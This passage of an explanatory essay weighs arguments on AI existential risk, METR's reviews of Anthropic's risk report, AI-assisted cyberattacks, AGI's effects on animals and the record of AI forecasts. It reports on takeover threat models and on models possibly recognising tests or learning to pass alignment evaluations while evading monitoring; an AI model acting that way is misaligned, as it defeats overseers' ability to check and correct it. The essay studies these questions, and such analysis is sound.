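| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

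The total is very sensitive to the steps people disagree about most. Recent progress might justify raising the first figure to 95 per cent, but this would raise the total only to about 7.5 per cent. Changing both 40 per cent figures to 80 per cent would raise Carlsmith's original total to about 21 per cent.

Yudkowsky objects to this way of reasoning in general. He thinks people who divide an event into stages tend to give each stage a moderate probability, which makes almost anything look unlikely if there are enough stages. Six stages at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of 53 per cent, while six at 60 per cent give less than 5 per cent. People also tend to forget that the later stages are more likely if the early ones have happened. Soares adds that a good outcome also needs many things to go right.

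Multiplying the probabilities is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. But Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power. It leaves out a human group using an obedient AI to seize power, and a gradual loss of human power in which no AI seeks power.

### Rival systems as a check

If several companies and countries have powerful AI, each system might stop the others from taking over, as rival states do today. This is more likely if progress spreads across the whole economy, as Hanson expects, than if one project gets far ahead of the rest, as Yudkowsky expects. People could also use some AI systems to watch others.

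A balance of power among AI systems might prevent one of them from ruling everyone, but it would keep people in charge only if at least some of the powerful systems were on humanity's side. Rivalry between nations has given gorillas little say in what happens to them. Rival AI systems might reach agreements that left people out, and systems from different developers could share a fault if they were trained in similar ways. Developers might also give their agents more freedom than they would like, for fear of falling behind.

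### How dangerous are the systems of 2026?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it is right, mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one.

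Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions.

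METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that does AI research.

Neither review is evidence that a superintelligence would turn against people, since both concern much weaker models. But if people are protected mainly by the models' limited abilities, that protection will shrink as the models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that high scores on alignment tests may mean only that the models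 learned in training to do well on them. This supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because developers could not at present show that a superintelligence was safe, but it does not establish that one would kill everyone.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

People can also misuse AI on purpose, and such misuse has already spread quickly. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine software made for testing a company's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

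The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit only known kinds of weakness, they are easy to detect, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. People chose the targets, so the attacks provide little evidence about whether machines would develop dangerous goals of their own.

They are better evidence about diffusion. A hospital has to make sure a new tool is safe, while a criminal can profit from an agent that fails a thousand times and works once. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slow harmful uses less than beneficial ones. The attacks also succeed largely because organisations have put off repairs they already knew how to make, which does not suggest that institutions would adapt quickly to a larger threat.

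AI also helps defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. But David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on rival AI systems to keep one another in check.

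Attackers may soon have better tools. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, anyone with suitable hardware could have similar abilities by the middle of 2027. That would be a serious problem for hospitals, banks and power companies, but it would be far from ending humanity.

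### The case for taking the risk

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for otherwise fatal heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of AI companies sometimes make. A patient who refuses the surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars and pandemics.

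His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

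(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, which is still much more than most people would accept from an ordinary technology.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of delay and so missing the benefits. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by more than about 2 percentage points. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the best delay is between a few months and several years. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before full release, when researchers can study the real system. He also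 warns that a badly planned pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The calculation counts only people alive now, so if everyone died, it would count about eight billion lost lives but none of the people who might have lived later. In earlier work, Bostrom gave those future people enormous weight and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. People alive today also have different interests, since a year's delay does almost no harm to a healthy child, but someone who is dying may not live that long.

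Häggström objects that the calculation assumes a narrow concern with one's own well-being, which differs greatly from what most people want. He cares about future generations, for example, whom the calculation leaves out. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk that AI would kill everyone in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also finds Bostrom's disclaimer about policy too convenient, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

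Häggström's strongest objection is about consent, which Bostrom does not discuss. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but if a few companies or governments build superintelligence, they will take the risk for everyone, including people who would rather keep the 40 years they expect to have.

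## What could it do to other species?

Other animals can't consent to the risk from a superintelligence either. One that rebuilt the Earth for its own purposes would destroy their habitats, whatever it thought of people. The paperclip machine in Bostrom's 2003 paper turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted other sentient creatures to share in the benefits if things went well. He expected little need to haggle over the shares, because even a tiny one could provide a long and excellent life.

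AGI could affect animals by pursuing its own goals or by serving human wishes, including the wish for cheap meat. AI also takes up land, water and energy, whatever people use it for.

### The human precedent

Humans are the only generally intelligent species known to have spread across the planet, and their spread harmed most other large mammals. More than 178 species of large mammals died out in the Quaternary extinction, mostly within the last 50,000 years, according to Ritchie (2021). Human hunters probably caused much of this, though researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of wild land mammals was about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and has since fallen by roughly 85 per cent. Figures for the time before humans spread are very uncertain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented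 sustainability policies* points out.

More recent figures are firmer. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) covers land and sea, and Weizmann USA, which supports the institute behind the study, gives its current total for wild mammals:

| | 1850s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | 200 million tonnes | 60 million tonnes |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 million tonnes | about 1,100 million tonnes |

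Humans and livestock make up 98 per cent of the total weight of land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals* (2025).

Outright extinction is rarer than these figures might suggest. Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have disappeared since 1500, less than half a per cent of those conservationists have assessed (*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, 2025). About three-quarters lived only on islands, where the main cause of extinction is invasive species. Losses peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s and have since slowed.

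Their data also include 989 extinct species out of about 163,000 assessed, or roughly 12 extinctions a year for every million species. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* puts the natural rate between 0.1 and 1, and the rate over the past 500 years at 150 to 260. Part of the gap between 12 and that higher estimate may come from unrecorded extinctions, especially among small invertebrates. Even a rate of 12 is at least 12 times the natural rate, and it doesn't count species that survive in much smaller numbers.

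The precedent supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky in one important way, because much of the damage was a side effect. Farmers cleared land for fields, and ships carried rats to the islands. The island birds had evolved no defence against rats, just as no animal has evolved one against machines.

AGI would differ from humans in other ways. People bred enormous numbers of cattle, pigs and chickens because they eat them, while a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep any. People also have a reason to stop before destroying everything, because they depend on fertile soil, pollinating insects and breathable air, but a machine might need none of these. However, developers can at least try to give a machine some concern for animals, whereas nobody designed human appetites.

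A machine with its own goals would not necessarily be worse for animals than the alternatives. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, warns that such a machine need not care about the suffering of weaker creatures, but leaves open whether it would increase suffering overall. If it covered the planet with factories, it would destroy everything else, including the livestock farms where animals now suffer. But total suffering might rise if it then created huge numbers of digital minds that could suffer.

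### If the machines do what people want

An obedient AGI could also be bad for animals. People already kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year, according to figures cited in *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). If an AGI made meat so cheap that people ate 5 per cent more of it, farms would kill about 3.5 billion more land animals a year.

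Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a machine would do what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that animals would then count only as much as these improved humans cared about them. He compares this to a machine that extrapolated only the wishes of men. Women might do well if the improved men were fair, but nobody would accept that arrangement if the machine could include everyone's wishes. Moret thinks factory farming is a reason to expect the improved humans to be less fair to animals than the improved men would be to women.

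Moret reports two replies. Yudkowsky argues that if animals' interests ought to count, wiser humans would realise this, and the machine would act accordingly. Russell argues that people already care about animals to some extent, and that it is hard to justify building a machine that gives their interests more weight than people do. Yudkowsky's reply works only if reflection reliably leads people to the right moral view, which Moret doubts. Moret's alternative is to include the interests of all sentient beings directly, but somebody would then have to work out what a fish would want if it knew more. He accepts that practical difficulties might outweigh his argument.

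### The footprint of ordinary AI

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics had largely ignored animals even though AI already affected them. The following year, Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker classified the possible harms. People can use AI to harm animals on purpose, legally in a slaughterhouse or illegally when poaching. They can also harm animals by accident, either directly, as when a driverless car hits a dog, or indirectly, through pollution from a data centre. Coghlan and Parker also count failing to use AI where it would help animals as a harm.

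Automated farming could help or harm animals. Cameras and microphones can detect a limping cow or a coughing pig before a worker would notice. They also let one worker supervise more animals, so a farmer might use them to run a bigger and more crowded farm. If the software is designed only to maximize profit, it will protect an animal's health only while doing so is profitable.

Data centres need land and cooling water as well as electricity. They now take up very little land compared with farming, which covers nearly half of the world's habitable land. But if the area they cover doubled every two years, it would be about a thousand times larger in twenty years.

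### How language models treat animals

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models give any weight to animals' interests. Much of this work looks for speciesism, meaning discrimination based on species. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, found it in how models trained on news, Wikipedia and Twitter associated animals' names with positive adjectives. AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, tests models with questions taken from Reddit or generated artificially, and another model scores the answers for the harm they might do to animals.

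Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements, including one about loving a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. Many people also see nothing wrong with a leather jacket, so this doesn't show that the models give animals less weight than the public does. In another test, seven models chose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, while people still favoured the human.

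A model's actions can differ from its statements. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. One customer wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Across all 13 scenarios, choosing at random would have avoided harmful outings 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and the others between 19 and 40 per cent.

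This is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the best match for the request, and they don't know what human travel agents would have booked. When the instructions described a company that cared about people, animals and places, the rate at which the models avoided harmful outings rose by 48 percentage points on average. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They more often avoided activities whose publicity focused on animal welfare, so they may be repeating public criticism rather than applying a principle of their own.

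*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would use fuel to spare animals. Nine models each directed two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 units out of about 200. The tractors had enough fuel to harvest everything and spare every animal. One version of the instructions listed moral conduct among the things that would be scored, without mentioning animals, and the other left morality out.

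| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could work the controls. When the instructions mentioned morality, Haiku reasoned that a pig was a living creature and worth the fuel, but when they didn't, it called the pig "just an obstacle". Even with morality mentioned, deleting four lines about how the tractor worked cut Gemini's rate from 39 to about 4 per cent, and turning off Haiku's reasoning raised its rate from 4.5 to 94 per cent. Some models wrote that it was only a game, so they might behave differently with a real tractor.

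All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Jotautaitė and colleagues that models almost always refused to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but usually continued the same sentences about pigs, cows and chickens. The two results are consistent if models rank pets and popular animals first, then other animals that people own, and last unowned animals such as boars and opossums. That ranking would be bad for wildlife if such models ran much of the world's machinery.

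Developers can train models to show more concern for animals, but the effect may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77 per cent on their test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

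The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk, but it doesn't require developers to use any particular test.

### The hopeful case

AGI could help animals without changing anyone's values. If it found a way to make meat, milk and leather without animals, and people liked the products as much and paid less for them, farms would keep fewer animals. Inventing these products might not be enough, though, because Italy and several American states have banned the sale of meat grown from cells, and many people would want traditional meat even if it cost more.

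*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024) suggests that a system for evaluating models' concern for animals could help in veterinary medicine, farming and wildlife protection. Conservationists already use AI to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and to detect the sound of chainsaws in forests. Scientists also use it to study how animals communicate. In 2024, Michael Pardo and colleagues used machine learning to work out which elephant a call was addressed to. The program was right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent by chance, which suggests that elephants use something like names. Such discoveries might make people more sympathetic to elephants, but a poacher could use a convincing imitation of a call as a lure.

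Forecasts of how AGI would affect other species are very uncertain, partly because people disagree about what would count as success. Most conservationists would be delighted if an AGI restored forests and filled them with wild animals. Moret thinks suffering may outweigh everything else in the lives of most wild animals, and counts the spread of wildlife to other planets among the worst possible outcomes.

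### Is general intelligence good for the species that has it?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may endanger even the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year, but larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly. The animals that survived the asteroid 66 million years ago tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and researchers do not list brain size among the factors they think saved them. Humans have invented nuclear weapons and may be able to engineer pandemics. Klotz thinks such dangers come with general intelligence itself, so that even a well-aligned AGI would create them.

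The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and humans are only one. At the natural extinction rate, a typical species lasts between one and ten million years, so humans, at 300,000 years, are still young. The mass extinctions are weak evidence about general intelligence, since none of the animals involved had it. Klotz considers it speculative that intelligence could prevent such a disaster, but in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. That was 77 years after the first nuclear explosion, however, which fits Klotz's claim that intelligent species invent dangers faster than defences.

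Klotz acknowledges that we see only the simple species that survived, not the many that died out, and that machines may differ from animals in important ways. We know of only one generally intelligent species, and it is still alive, so nobody can tell whether such species tend to destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that people who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable. This demand is reasonable, but the history of nuclear weapons is much better evidence for it than the history of horseshoe crabs.

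## How good have forecasts on both sides been?

Many predictions about AI gave dates that have now passed, so we can check them. Enthusiasts and sceptics have both made bad ones. In the past few years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. They did better on its effects on jobs and the economy, which have so far been small. Hardly any predictions about takeoff can be checked yet.

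### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dates

Bostrom's 1998 case for superintelligence by 2033 included separate forecasts about hardware and brain science. He based the hardware forecasts on Moore's law, which he took to mean that computer speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach his lower estimate of the brain's power, 10¹⁴ operations a second, between 2004 and 2008, and his upper estimate, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower mark by October 2005, and Fugaku had passed the upper one by 2020. Bostrom was less confident in the later dates than he needed to be, because he thought Moore's law was a poor guide beyond about 2012.

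Bostrom's forecast about brain science did worse. As "a wild guess", he gave neuroscientists until 2012 to learn enough about the brain for programmers to copy its methods, and they did not manage it. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the present boom in AI. But its makers had trained it with backpropagation, the method Bostrom thought would not scale, so he got the year of the breakthrough right more or less by accident.

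Yudkowsky's early predictions were much too early. In 2001, when he was about 21, he expected the small team at his institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team did not, and he later disowned much of what he wrote in those years.

By the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was more careful about dates, but he still thought a small project might suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. So far the leading systems have come from large companies and have improved in small steps, so Hanson and Christiano described how AI would develop up to 2026 better than Yudkowsky did. His main claim, about what happens once machines do the research themselves, is still untested.

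Yudkowsky came closer than Christiano in forecasting whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, and the ratio of their forecasts means the result favours Yudkowsky's view of progress by only about two to one.

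### What sceptics said machines would not do

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to discuss poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter had overestimated how much intelligence chess requires, and the victory did not bring AGI much closer. Some of the tasks that sceptics choose today may also be solved without much progress towards AGI.

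Claims about language have failed faster. Landgrebe and Smith claimed in a 2022 book that nobody could collect enough data for open-ended conversation, and ChatGPT appeared the same year. LeCun's example of the object on the table, also from 2022, failed about as quickly.

The most recent failure was Marcus's, about AI in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt forecast fast progress there, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Sixteen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

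Marcus did better with his predictions for 2025. He said that AGI would not arrive that year, that agents would attract a lot of hype but remain unreliable, and that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce. In October 2025, even the best agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Some well-known enthusiasts got 2025 wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were:

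- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that radiologists would soon be obsolete.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman's, that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one correct forecast in five is not a fair measure of enthusiasts in general. Amodei was late rather than completely wrong, at least about his own company, where AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code by May 2026. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever the heads of AI companies expect in six months will take six to eighteen months.

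### What surveys of experts say

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. About 31 per cent replied, or 170 people. The median answer was a 50 per cent chance by 2040.

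AI Impacts, a research group, has since run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. Their main question is when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's.

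| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | What machines could do | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The same | 2047 |
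| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The answers in the last two rows are 69 years apart, though they should be the same or nearly so, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every job. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. Before answering about all jobs, people had to consider several particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think harder about obstacles. The gap was not a fluke, since it was also more than sixty years in the two earlier surveys.

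A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and others for the probability that machines could do so by fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead. On average, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. That 17-year difference is larger than the change in the forecast date after seven years of AI progress.

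AI experts also disagree about method. For a 2025 panel report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers on whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. They could be right and AGI could still arrive early, if someone finds a new approach. How to read their answer also depends on what counts as current. Someone who thought in early 2025 that larger chatbots would never be enough might not have meant to rule out models that reason at length, use tools and learn by trial and error.

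Even professional forecasting researchers can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and members of the public. In 2025 it asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert said 23 per cent, and the institute wrongly reported this as the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records the institute's correction.

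### How accurate have forecasters been?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts 8.6 per cent.

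The participants expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Expertise did not help much overall, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. The institute also found no link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views about the danger of human extinction. Someone who forecasts test scores well may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging whether AI will be catastrophic.

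People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. They expected a best score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test (88 per cent, against an actual 80.9) and too low on a hacking test (62 per cent, against 82). Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

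AI systems have sometimes reached or nearly reached the levels in recent expert forecasts much sooner than the experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one recent batch. In spring 2026, experts expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

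The largest error was about famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars. Forecasters had made several predictions about when AI would solve one:

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | About 2054 |
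| Experts on the institute's panel, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 |
| 17 people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, mid-2026 | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |
| 230 people on Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves the next one that anyone solves | 38% |

The first forecast comes from a survey that Todd cites, the second from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the third from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) and the last from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The experts behind the 60 per cent figure disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave no more than 30, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

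The Riemann proof clearly meets the panel's wording, fourteen years early. It does not yet meet the third question's, because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He says he expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

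Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that progress had kept surprising her in recent years, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a test that hardly any human could pass, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

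His co-founder Shane Legg uses a much lower standard, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's forecasts have been unusually consistent. In 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, and 2028 as the average of his estimates.

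The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its panel expects a longer wait. The paper's definition of artificial general intelligence requires a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

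| Who and when | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Beats nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
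| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, they put the chance of AGI at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Someone who held all the median views would also see an 80 per cent chance of AGI arriving before 2100, so their overall chance would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), around 2057.

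Definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2057. Timing may also explain some of it, since the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and the Riemann proof. But the AI Futures Project's standard is at least as high as the panel's, so much of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has changed quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their expectations had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Even the most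 aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the group now infers. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a forecast that can move this far on a single uncertain report is not very stable.

A forecast without a definition is even harder to use. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) criticizes the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich does score his own predictions, and counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But unless he defines AGI, he could score this one either way.

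### Who is answering, and why

Surveys can't draw a random sample of informed people, because no list of them exists. Researchers who chose a career in AI may be more hopeful about it than those who left. About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, though most of the groups Grace and colleagues compared had responded at similar rates. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review came mostly through the social media posts and newsletter of a group that warns about AI, and three-quarters of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

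Money could bias forecasts in either direction. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to play down its dangers, as tobacco companies did with smoking. The same people may have a reason to exaggerate its abilities, since investors pay for the promise of AGI. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, while researchers who warn about AI may depend on donors who share their fears. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer forecasts with clear terms and a published record.

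### Separate records for separate questions

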